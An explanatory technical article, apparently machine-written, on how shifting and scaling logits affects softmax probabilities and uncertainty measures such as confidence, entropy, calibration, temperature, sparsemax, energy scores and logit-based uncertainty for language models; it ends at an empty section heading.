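# How the scale and shift of logits affect softmax measures of uncertainty

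## Logits, softmax and the uncertainty measures built on them

The softmax function turns a list of real numbers, called logits, into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Most neural networks that choose among a fixed set of options end with it, including image classifiers, which choose an object category, and language models, which choose the next word. It is natural to read the outputs as probabilities and use them to measure uncertainty. For example, a model looks more certain when it puts 0.99 on one option than when it spreads its probability over ten.

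Adding the same number to every logit of a prediction (a shift) does not change the softmax probabilities. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number (a change of scale) usually changes the probabilities but keeps the options in the same order. Softmax measures of uncertainty therefore depend on both how the options compare with one another and the overall scale of the model's logits.

### From scores to probabilities

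A classifier assigns each input to one of K classes. In a neural-network classifier, the input passes through a series of layers, each computing a new list of numbers from the previous one. The final layer has one list of weights per class. For each class, it multiplies the incoming numbers by that class's weights and adds the products to get the logit, so each input has K logits.

A language model does the same with a much longer list of options. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines it as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token in its vocabulary is a class. In the textbook's example the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program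 draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Generating a page of text therefore produces hundreds of softmax distributions, one per token.

Softmax itself takes two steps. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the total:

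p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

For a three-class prediction with logits z = (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by this sum gives the probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). When one logit exceeds another by 1, its class is always e times as probable, and here 0.665 is 2.718 times 0.245.

Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs used the softmax formula in physics for the probability that a system occupies a state of a given energy, and R. Duncan Luce later reached the same form in the theory of choice. In 1989 Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, proposed it for the output layer of neural networks and named it softmax, because it is a smooth version of the rule that gives all the probability to the largest score. Softmax can also be derived by optimisation, as the distribution that best balances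 a high average score against a bonus for spreading probability out.

### Measures of uncertainty

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, name the two measures most often computed from a softmax output. One is the largest probability, here called confidence and in many papers maximum softmax probability (MSP). In the example it is 0.665. The other is entropy, minus the sum of p log p over all classes. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and the example gives 0.271 + 0.344 + 0.217 = 0.832 nats. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. For three classes that maximum is 1.099 nats. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret. In the example e^0.832 is about 2.3, so the prediction is about as uncertain as an even choice among 2.3 options.

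Entropy can change when confidence does not, because entropy depends on the whole distribution and confidence depends only on the top probability. If the top class keeps its probability of 0.665 but the other two classes share the rest equally, confidence stays the same and entropy rises from 0.832 to 0.870.

Some people work directly with the logits instead of the probabilities. The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in the example. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities, so it compares only those two classes and gives no information about the rest.

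Researchers often compare two distributions over the same classes using the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. For each class, it takes the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. The result is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The divergence from the example distribution to the uniform one is 0.266 nats, which is the gap between the maximum entropy of 1.099 and the actual entropy of 0.832. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result, because it changes the weights.

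All of these are calculated from one model output, without using the right answer. Calibration also depends on the right answers, and it is a property of a collection of predictions rather than a single one. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among many predictions with a confidence of 0.665, about two thirds turn out correct. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, measure it in the usual way, with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions by confidence, divide them into bins, take the difference between average confidence and average accuracy in each bin, and average the sizes of these differences over the bins. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that the result is sensitive to the choice of bins.

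Calibration is simplest for language models when the whole answer is one token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains that for a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D form a prediction that a grader can check. Hao and colleagues restrict the softmax to those four tokens so that their probabilities add up to 1. Open-ended answers are harder because many different strings of tokens can express the same meaning.

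Uncertainty can also be divided by source into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data can reduce it. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a network trained to read handwritten digits. It should have aleatoric uncertainty about a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, and epistemic uncertainty about a photograph of a shirt, because its training data contains no information about shirts.

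The entropy of a single softmax output does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The usual method, which Gillis and Trappenberg set out, needs several models, or several plausible versions of one model. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. For example, if one model gives (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and another gives the same numbers in reverse, each has an entropy of 0.832 nats. Their average, (0.378, 0.245, 0.378), has an entropy of 1.080 nats, so the epistemic part is 0.248 nats, which is due entirely to the models' disagreement.

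Researchers disagree about how sound the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either type depending on the model class and the input features. *Position* (2025), a critique of how the terms apply to language-model agents, considers a case in which only two candidate models remain, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if defined by disagreement between the models, but close to zero if defined by the number of plausible models left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the whole scheme and argues for replacing it. When discussing scale and shift, it is safer to claim only that confidence and entropy describe one output distribution, and that identifying the source of the uncertainty requires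 more information than that distribution provides.

### Shifting and scaling the example

Adding 10 to each logit of the example changes z to (12, 11, 10). This multiplies every exponential and their sum by the same factor, about 22,026, so the softmax probabilities don't change, and neither do confidence, entropy, margin and KL divergence. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes the shift as a freedom in the logits that carries no information about the prediction.

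Now multiply the logits by 2, or by one half. The gaps between the logits grow or shrink, and the probabilities follow.

| Version | Logits | Probabilities | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 0) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 1 | 0.832 |
| Plus 10 | (12, 11, 10) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 1 | 0.832 |
| Doubled | (4, 2, 0) | (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) | 2 | 0.441 |
| Halved | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) | 0.5 | 1.020 |

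Doubling the logits cuts the entropy nearly in half and raises confidence from 0.665 to 0.867. Halving them brings the entropy close to its maximum. The order of the classes is the same in every row, so the model's top choice and accuracy don't change. The KL divergence from the original distribution to the one from the doubled logits is 0.160 nats, and the reverse is 0.116 nats.

Practitioners usually describe this operation with a temperature T, dividing all the logits by T before softmax. Doubling the logits is therefore the same as setting T to 0.5. The inverse temperature, β = 1/T, is the factor that multiplies the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the entropy of a single prediction never rises as β grows.

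Doubling the logits also changes calibration. If the model is right on two thirds of the inputs that produce logits like these, the original version is well calibrated and the doubled version is overconfident by 20 percentage points, though both give the same answers.

### What people do with the measures

Gillis and Trappenberg list the main uses of uncertainty measures: deciding when to abstain, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and choosing which examples to send to human labellers. In most cases people either compare a score with a fixed cutoff or sort inputs by it, and increasingly they also compare the scores of different models. Each of these practices involves an assumption about scale.

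Fixed thresholds are the most sensitive to the scale of the logits, because a threshold tuned at one scale may not suit another. In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise passes the case on, for instance to a person. With a threshold of 0.8, the example prediction goes to the person in its original form but is accepted when its logits are doubled. Systems that choose between cheap and expensive language models use similar thresholds. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) keeps a small local model's suggestion if the average probability of its first few tokens exceeds a threshold, and otherwise calls a larger model in the cloud. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) sends each question to the cheapest model first and accepts the reply if its tokens have a mean log-probability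 of at least −1.5 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% per token. A reply whose tokens all have a probability of 0.245, like the second class in the example, would pass with a mean of −1.41. If the logits were doubled, the same tokens would have a probability of 0.117 and a mean of −2.14, and the question would go to a larger model.

Sorting by entropy needs only the order of the scores, but that order can change with the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by a common factor above 1 lowers the entropies, and a factor below 1 raises them, but neither always keeps them in the same order. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train language models to reason, and let only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy contribute to the updates. Training on the other 80% alone substantially reduced performance,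 which suggests that the ranking captured a real difference between tokens. Using the ranking still means assuming that the current scale is the right one for comparing them.

Comparisons between models require the strongest assumption, that logits of the same size indicate the same degree of certainty in two separately trained networks. There is good reason to doubt this. Hao and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.262 for a strong image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fitting a single temperature on separate images reduced the error to 0.030 without changing the classifier's answers, so most of the original error came from the scale of the logits. Their method for dividing questions between a small and a large model treats the two models' confidences as comparable only after this calibration.

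In language models too, a drop in entropy could come from a change of scale or from retraining, and the two cannot be distinguished from entropy alone. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy token by token in five models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Entropy was much lower on the assistant's turns than on the user's. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, where the next token was nearly certain, and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, equivalent to an even choice among nearly six tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning, a part of post-training, and also ran the untuned models at lower temperatures. Both changes reduced entropy and raised the log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability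 that a model gave to the token that actually came next. Lowering the temperature only changes the scale of the logits, whereas tuning retrains the network, and the effect of tuning varied with the size of the model.

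## Softmax as an argmax with an entropy bonus

The most direct way to turn logits into a choice is argmax, which takes the class with the largest logit. Softmax solves the same problem with an added entropy bonus. This formulation explains where the exponentials come from and why the probabilities depend on the scale of the logits but not on their shift.

### The optimisation problem

Suppose a model has produced the logits z_1, …, z_K and someone has to choose a list of probabilities p over the K classes. One way to grade a choice is by its average score, p·z = p_1 z_1 + … + p_K z_K, which is the average logit of a class drawn at random from p. If nothing else counted, the best p would put all the probability on the class with the largest logit. Now add the entropy of p, multiplied by a positive number T:

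maximise p·z + T·H(p) over all p with p_i ≥ 0 and p_1 + … + p_K = 1

T is the temperature of the resulting softmax. In this problem, one nat of entropy adds as much to the objective as T units of average score.

The usual method for a maximum under a constraint is to subtract a term that is zero whenever the constraint holds, multiplied by an unknown number μ (a Lagrange multiplier), and then set the derivatives to zero. Here the function is

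L = Σ p_i z_i − T Σ p_i log p_i − μ (Σ p_i − 1)

and its derivative with respect to p_i is zero when

z_i − T log p_i − T − μ = 0

Solving for p_i gives exp(z_i/T) times a factor that depends only on T and μ, and so is the same for every class. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, this factor is 1 / Σ exp(z_j/T), which gives p = softmax(z/T). The exponential comes from inverting the logarithm in the entropy.

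The calculation ignored the condition that no probability may be negative. This is safe because the slope of −p log p is infinite at p = 0, so moving a little probability to a class with zero probability always raises the total. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) gives this argument formally and notes that the solution is unique. It is unique because the average score is linear in p and the entropy is strictly concave.

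The maximum of the average score plus T times the entropy, p·z + T·H(p), is T·logsumexp(z/T), where logsumexp is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. Under softmax, log p_i = z_i/T − logsumexp(z/T). The entropy is minus the average of log p_i, so H(p) = logsumexp(z/T) − p·z/T. Multiplying this by T and adding p·z cancels the average score and leaves T·logsumexp(z/T).

For z = (2, 1, 0), the table compares four candidate distributions at two weights on the entropy bonus. The last distribution is the softmax of the doubled logits.

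| Candidate p | Average score | Entropy (nats) | Value at T = 1 | Value at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 1.099 | 2.099 | 1.549 |
| (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 1.575 | 0.832 | **2.408** | 1.991 |
| (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) | 1.851 | 0.441 | 2.292 | **2.071** |

At T = 1, the ordinary softmax probabilities score highest, at 2.408, which is the logarithm of 7.389 + 2.718 + 1. At T = 0.5, they score slightly lower than putting all the probability on the top class, and the sharper softmax distribution scores highest.

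A candidate q falls short of the maximum by T times the KL divergence from q to softmax(z/T), which follows from an identity that Mattei and Loureiro use. At T = 1, the uniform distribution falls short by 0.309 and the one-hot choice by 0.408. The second value is −log 0.665, the log loss of the softmax prediction when its top class is correct. Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, the identity also proves without calculus that softmax is the best choice.

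### Bounds and limits

The objective gives quick bounds on logsumexp. Putting all the probability on the top class is an allowed choice with a value of max z, so the maximum is at least that large. No choice has an average score above max z or an entropy above log K, so

max z ≤ T·logsumexp(z/T) ≤ max z + T log K

For the example at T = 1, the bounds are 2 and 3.099, and the value is 2.408. The upper bound is exact when all the logits are equal. As T shrinks, the bounds close in on max z, so people call logsumexp a smooth maximum. Its derivative with respect to z_i is p_i, so a small increase in z_i raises the smooth maximum by about p_i times that increase. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives softmax from this derivative and calls it "softargmax", which is a more accurate name because the function approximates the position of the maximum, not its size.

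As T falls towards 0, the entropy term becomes negligible next to differences in average score, and softmax(z/T) approaches argmax. If several classes tie for the largest logit, any split of the probability among them has the same average score, so the entropy term selects the even split. With logits (2, 2, 0), the limit is (0.5, 0.5, 0). As T grows without limit, the entropy term dominates and the solution approaches the uniform distribution. Girardin and Regnault (2015) prove both limits in *Escort distributions minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a large deviations principle*. For the first, they divide every class's term by that of the most probable class, which leaves a 1 for each tied class and, for the others, numbers below 1 raised to a power that grows as T falls.

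### Where the shift and the scale enter

Adding a constant c to every logit changes the average score from p·z to p·z + c, because the probabilities sum to 1. Every candidate gains c, so the same candidate still has the highest value. With 10 added to each logit, the T = 1 column of the table becomes 12, 12.099, 12.408 and 12.292. The probabilities stay the same, but the optimal value rises by 10, which changes scores computed from logsumexp, such as the energy score.

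Scaling the logits changes the balance between the two terms. Doubling the logits at T = 1 changes the objective to 2(p·z) + H(p), which is twice p·z + 0.5·H(p). The factor of two does not change which p maximizes the objective, so doubling the logits has the same effect as halving T. In general, dividing the objective by T gives p·(z/T) + H(p), so the solution depends on the logits and the temperature only through z/T. The odds implied by a logit gap of 1 therefore depend on the temperature. They are e to 1 at T = 1, about 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5, and about 1.6 to 1 at T = 2.

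### Replacing the entropy

The argument about the shift needs only probabilities that sum to 1 and a score that enters as p·z, so it should hold for any other bonus in place of the entropy. In *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention*, Mensch and Blondel (2018) prove that adding c to every score raises the maximum by c for any objective of the form p·z − Ω(p), where Ω is a strongly convex function (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount). Softmax is the case where Ω is minus the entropy.

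The best-known alternative is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed as a replacement for softmax that can give some classes a probability of exactly zero. It uses Ω(p) = ½(p_1² + … + p_K²), a penalty that is smallest for the uniform distribution and largest when one class has all the probability. Completing the square shows that the best p is then the point closest to z, in ordinary straight-line distance, among all valid probability lists. The solution subtracts a threshold τ from every logit and replaces any negative result with zero:

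p_i = max(z_i − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the p_i sum to 1

For z = (2, 1, 0), sparsemax has a threshold of 1 and outputs (1, 0, 0). Adding 10 to every logit raises the threshold to 11 and leaves the output unchanged. Halving the logits to (1, 0.5, 0) lowers the threshold to 0.25 and changes the output to (0.75, 0.25, 0). Like softmax, sparsemax is unaffected by shifting the logits but depends on their scale.

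Softmax reaches a one-hot output only in the limit as T falls to zero. Martins and Astudillo show that when one logit is larger than all the others, sparsemax is one-hot at any positive T no larger than the gap between the top two logits. In the example this gap is 1, so sparsemax is already one-hot at T = 1, and doubling the logits doesn't change its output. Martins and Astudillo also used sparsemax to set how much weight a network gives each word in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It performed about as well as softmax and concentrated the weight on fewer words.

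The treatment of scale also generalises. Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, prove that multiplying any strictly convex Ω by T has the same effect as dividing the scores by T. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) gives sparsemax a temperature, and a smaller value produces more zeros. Some choices of Ω, such as the squared norm, are insensitive to scale over part of their range, but the size of the logits always determines how much weight the score has relative to the bonus.

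Some functions ignore scale. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2018) discusses sum-normalisation, which divides each score by the sum of the scores, and spherical softmax, which divides each squared score by the sum of the squares. The table applies all four functions to the example.

| Function | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Plus 10 | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|
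| Softmax | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) |
| Sparsemax | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
| Sum-normalisation | (0.667, 0.333, 0) | (0.364, 0.333, 0.303) | (0.667, 0.333, 0) |
| Spherical softmax | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.395, 0.332, 0.274) | (0.8, 0.2, 0) |

Laha and colleagues regard scale invariance as desirable. They point out that sparsemax gives the same one-hot answer for the scores (0, 1) and (100, 101), although the second pair looks nearly equal and a nearly even split would seem more sensible. This is a fair point if the scores have a natural zero, as counts and prices do. It is much weaker for the logits of a softmax classifier, where adding 100 to both doesn't change the predictions, so their distance from zero doesn't indicate how alike the classes are.

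Laha and colleagues point out that scale invariance also has a mathematical drawback. Any scale-invariant function is undefined when all the scores are zero, and it can change abruptly nearby, because shrinking a list of scores towards zero never changes the output. The lists (0.002, 0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001, 0.002) are almost identical, but sum-normalisation gives (0.667, 0.333, 0) for the first and (0, 0.333, 0.667) for the second. Slight numerical noise in near-zero scores could therefore reverse a prediction. Softmax gives nearly uniform probabilities for both lists.

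Unlike the squared norm, entropy gives a smooth maximum that can be computed in stages. Mensch and Blondel prove that, among bonuses that are sums of one term per class, only multiples of the entropy have this property. In the example, the logsumexp of the last two logits is log(e + 1) = 1.313, and the logsumexp of 2 and 1.313 is 2.408, the same as for all three logits. The last two classes can therefore be merged into one with a logit of 1.313, and the top class keeps its probability of 0.665. Algorithms that combine the solutions of small problems into the solution of a large one depend on this property.

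### Softmax from noisy scores

The softmax formula can also be derived without an entropy bonus. Suppose we add independent random noise to each logit and choose the class with the highest noisy score. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest value in a big sample, the probability of choosing class i is exactly its softmax probability. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) describes how programmers use this to draw samples from a model without computing the sum in the denominator of softmax.

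The proof uses the fact that standard Gumbel noise is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). The probability that every noisy score is below x is the product of K such terms, each shifted by its class's logit. This product equals exp(−Z e^(−x)), where Z = Σ exp(z_j). For class i to win with a score of x, its score must equal x and all the others must be below x. The density of this event is exp(z_i) · e^(−x) · exp(−Z e^(−x)). Substituting u = e^(−x) and integrating over all x gives exp(z_i)/Z, the softmax probability of class i.

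Luce's theory of choice assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Softmax has this property because p_i/p_j equals exp(z_i − z_j), so removing the third class from the example leaves the odds of the first two at e to 1. Daniel McFadden developed the noisy version into a standard tool of economics. In his random-utility model, each person picks the option with the highest utility, which is the sum of a part the economist can predict and a random part with a Gumbel distribution.

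In this account, a shift has no effect because adding 10 to every logit raises every noisy score by 10, so the same class has the highest score in every draw. This holds for any noise distribution. Gaussian noise, for instance, gives different probabilities from softmax, but they too depend only on the differences between the logits.

Scale also has a meaning here, as the size of the logits relative to the noise. Multiplying the noise by σ makes the winner follow softmax(z/σ), which is the same as setting the temperature to σ. Standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the margin of 1 in the example is about 0.78 standard deviations, and doubling the logits makes it 1.56. Doubling the scores and halving the noise give the same probabilities, so someone who sees only the choices cannot tell which happened. Economists therefore cannot estimate the absolute size of utilities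 from choice data, and they usually fix the size of the noise by convention.

Huijben and colleagues use arrivals at a scientific poster as an example. On average 8 students and 2 professors arrive per hour, independently and at random, so the first person to arrive is a student with probability 0.8. This is equivalent to the noisy contest, with each arrival rate equal to the exponential of a logit. Adding log 2 to both logits doubles the rates to 16 and 4 per hour. The first person then arrives after 3 minutes on average instead of 6, but is still a student with probability 0.8. Doubling the original logits instead squares the original rates, to 64 and 4, and raises the probability to 0.94.

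The waiting time depends on the total rate, whose logarithm is the logsumexp of the logits. It is independent of who arrives first, so knowing the winning class doesn't help in guessing the winning score. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* connects the winning score to the optimisation problem. If the Gumbel noise has size σ and mean zero, the average winning score is σ·logsumexp(z/σ). For the example at σ = 1 this is 2.408, which is also the maximum of average score plus entropy.

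Both derivations lead to the same conclusion about which features of the logits can affect the probabilities. Neither describes what happens inside a neural network. A trained classifier does not balance entropy against score, and it adds noise to its logits only if a programmer chooses to sample that way.

### The nearest distribution with a given entropy

The optimisation problem fixed the temperature T, which determined the entropy. One can instead fix the entropy and look for the best distribution that has it. Mattei and Loureiro report a theorem on this, a version of which goes back at least to Sgarro in 1978. Suppose a distribution p gives every class some probability and gives one class more than any other. Among all distributions q with a given entropy, the one with the smallest KL divergence from q to p is a tempered version of p, meaning softmax(βz) for some β ≥ 0. Geometers call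 this an information projection, by analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a surface.

This follows from the identity behind the earlier shortfalls, which at T = 1 is KL(q, p) = logsumexp(z) − q·z − H(q). The logsumexp does not depend on q, and the target fixes H(q), so the q with the largest average score has the smallest divergence. Finding it is the original optimisation problem with the entropy held constant, and the Lagrange multiplier on the entropy takes the place of T. In physics, the same problem appears with the objective and constraint swapped, as finding the distribution with the most entropy at a given average energy.

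In the example, the softmax of the doubled logits has a divergence of 0.116 from the original, and other distributions with the same entropy are further away. The divergence is 0.127 for (0.839, 0.161, 0), which drops the last class, and 0.142 for (0.883, 0.058, 0.058), which gives the two lower classes equal probability. Mattei and Loureiro give one example of raising the entropy and one of lowering it, both with a target of 0.9 nats. The confident prediction (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) reaches the target at β of about 0.37, and the hesitant prediction (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) reaches it at about 3.98.

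The condition of a single most probable class matters because tied classes always keep equal probabilities under tempering. Girardin and Regnault show, for the general case, that if m classes tie for first place, tempering can never bring the entropy down to log m or below. For logits (2, 2, 0), the entropy stays above log 2, or 0.693 nats. Distributions with lower entropy exist, and the nearest ones put all their probability on the two tied classes, unevenly. At a target of 0.3 nats these are (0.911, 0.089, 0) and (0.089, 0.911, 0), and the logits give no basis for choosing between them. Exact ties are rare in a trained network, but near-ties are common, and separating the probabilities of nearly tied classes takes a very large β.

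The theorem also depends on the choice of KL divergence, since under other measures of distance a tempered distribution is generally not the nearest. It is therefore a reason to prefer temperature over other ways of changing a prediction's entropy only if one accepts KL divergence, taken in this direction, as the measure of how much the prediction has changed. The theorem also applies to one prediction at a time. A single temperature for a whole dataset takes each prediction to the nearest distribution with its new entropy, but the new entropies still differ between predictions.

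Multiplying z by a positive constant does not change which q has the largest average score at a given entropy. The original, doubled and halved versions of the example are different distributions, but they have the same projection at any target entropy. If two people start from differently scaled copies of the same logits and each adjusts the temperature until the entropy is 0.9 nats, they get the same probabilities.

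## Adding a constant to every logit

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, and this shift is the only information in the logits that softmax discards. Several recent methods for language models and image classifiers start from the claim that softmax discards evidence about how much a model knows. If that claim is right, the evidence must lie in the shift.

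### What softmax removes

Adding 10 to the example's logits did not change its probabilities, and neither would adding any other constant c. Since exp(z_i + c) = e^c · exp(z_i), the factor e^c cancels from the softmax fraction. The constant can also differ between inputs, so a network could add 10 to every logit for one photograph and subtract 3 from every logit for another without changing any probability.

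For the converse, take logarithms of the softmax formula, which gives log p_i = z_i − logsumexp(z). Subtracting the same equation for class j leaves

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

so the probabilities determine every gap between two logits. Two lists of logits with the same probabilities have the same gaps, and lists with the same gaps differ only by a shift. K logits therefore carry K − 1 numbers about the prediction, plus a common level that has no effect on it. For the running example (2, 1, 0), the two numbers are the gaps of 1 and 1.

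Many lists of logits give the same prediction, so it helps to have a standard one. Subtracting the mean of a list from each of its logits gives the centred logits, and subtracting the logsumexp instead gives the log-probabilities. The four lists in the table all give the probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

| Version | Logits | Mean | Logsumexp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.408 |
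| Plus 10 | (12, 11, 10) | 11 | 12.408 |
| Centred | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1.408 |
| Log-probabilities | (−0.408, −1.408, −2.408) | −1.408 | 0 |

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so any function of those probabilities is unchanged too. Conversely, any quantity computed from logits that does not change under such a shift has the same value when computed from the log-probabilities, because these are the logits shifted by a constant. For example, the logit margin equals log p_1 − log p_2, where p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities of the top two classes. Using logits instead of probabilities therefore adds information only if the measure changes when a constant is added to every logit.

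In practice, rounding can give predictions with different margins the same confidence. Just below 1, single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A two-class prediction with a margin of 20 has a second probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so its confidence rounds to exactly 1, as does the confidence of a prediction with a margin of 30. The second probabilities don't round to zero, though, and their logarithms still give margins of 20 and 30.

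The common level of a model's logits can also change without affecting its predictions. Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that adding the same vector c to every class's weights adds the same amount to every logit of an input. That amount is c·h, where h is the vector entering the final layer, so it varies between inputs. Suppose one input has h = (1, 0) and a logsumexp of 5, and another has h = (0, 1) and a logsumexp of 8. Adding (10, 0) to every class's weights raises the first input's logsumexp to 15 and leaves the second's at 8. The first input now has the higher logsumexp, although the model's predictions are unchanged.

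### The case for the common level as evidence

The idea became popular with the energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020 for detecting inputs unlike the training data. The energy score is minus the logsumexp of the logits, sometimes with a temperature, and inputs like the training data should have low energy. The name comes from reading a classifier as a joint model of inputs and classes, in which each pair of an input x and a class y has a probability proportional to exp(z_y). Dividing by the total over the classes gives the usual softmax probabilities, while summing over the classes gives the input a probability proportional to exp(logsumexp(z)). If this reading is right, the logsumexp measures how typical the input is, which the softmax probabilities cannot.

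Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, prove that the energy is a linear function of the negative log of the input probability that the logits define, and on that basis call the energy a valid measure of epistemic uncertainty. The algebra is correct, but nothing in ordinary classifier training makes this probability match the real distribution of inputs. As their appendix explains, fitting it requires drawing artificial inputs from the model and raising their energies, which ordinary training doesn't do.

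The proof about rare classes has the same gap. In it, the logit for class y is log P(x|y) + log P(y) + C(x), where C(x) can be any function of the input that doesn't depend on the class. If C(x) is constant, the logsumexp tracks the probability of the input. If C(x) is −log P(x), the logits are log-probabilities and the logsumexp is 0 for every input, though the model's predictions are the same.

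A network can learn a meaningful total of its outputs if its training loss depends on that total. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) built such a network in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* by replacing softmax with a function that outputs non-negative evidence e_k for each class. Adding 1 to each e_k gives the parameters α_k of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is α_k/S, where S is the sum of the α_k, and the uncertainty is K/S, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, S is 50 and the uncertainty is 0.2. With no evidence, S is 10 and the uncertainty is 1.

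The loss is the squared error of the predicted probabilities plus the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. For example, two three-class outputs with evidence (3, 0, 0) and (39, 9, 9) both predict (0.667, 0.167, 0.167), but their uncertainties are 0.5 and 0.05. If the first class is correct, the squared error is 0.167 for both, while the variance is 0.071 for the first output and 0.008 for the second, so the total evidence affects the loss even when the predicted probabilities stay the same. A further penalty, phased in during training, pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero.

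Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the benefit by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary softmax network classifies it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between about 110 and 130, with high probability both times. The evidential network's uncertainty starts to rise at about 50 degrees.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, apply the same interpretation to language models that were not trained for it. Their method, LogTokU, uses the largest logits at each token directly as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. They developed it because probabilities can be a poor guide to what a model knows. When asked to name an American president, a Llama 2 model gave its most likely first token, "Barack", a probability of only 0.377, because many names would be correct. On an unsolved question about the future of the universe, it gave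 a very high probability to the one hypothesis it knew. A spread-out distribution may mean that the model knows several good answers or that it knows none, and entropy alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Ma and colleagues suggest that logits can reflect how much evidence a model was trained on, even when the softmax probabilities don't. They compare a model trained on a question 3 times, with answers a, b and c, to one trained on it 3,000 times with the same three answers. Both might give each answer a probability of one third, but the second should have larger logits. They also note that the logits [20, 18] and [30, 28], which differ by 10 in each position, both give the probabilities [0.88, 0.12]. LogTokU computes epistemic uncertainty as the number of logits used, divided by the sum of those logits after adding 1 to each. This gives 2/40 = 0.05 for the first pair and 2/60 = 0.033 for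 the second, so the method treats the second pair as better supported.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same group, applies the idea to whole answers. It samples several answers to a question and clusters them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. For each answer, it averages the negative logits of the generated tokens. A cluster's score is the sum of its answers' averages, divided by the number of answers sampled. When all the answers agree, semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong, but this method still gives a score.

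### What training does to the common level

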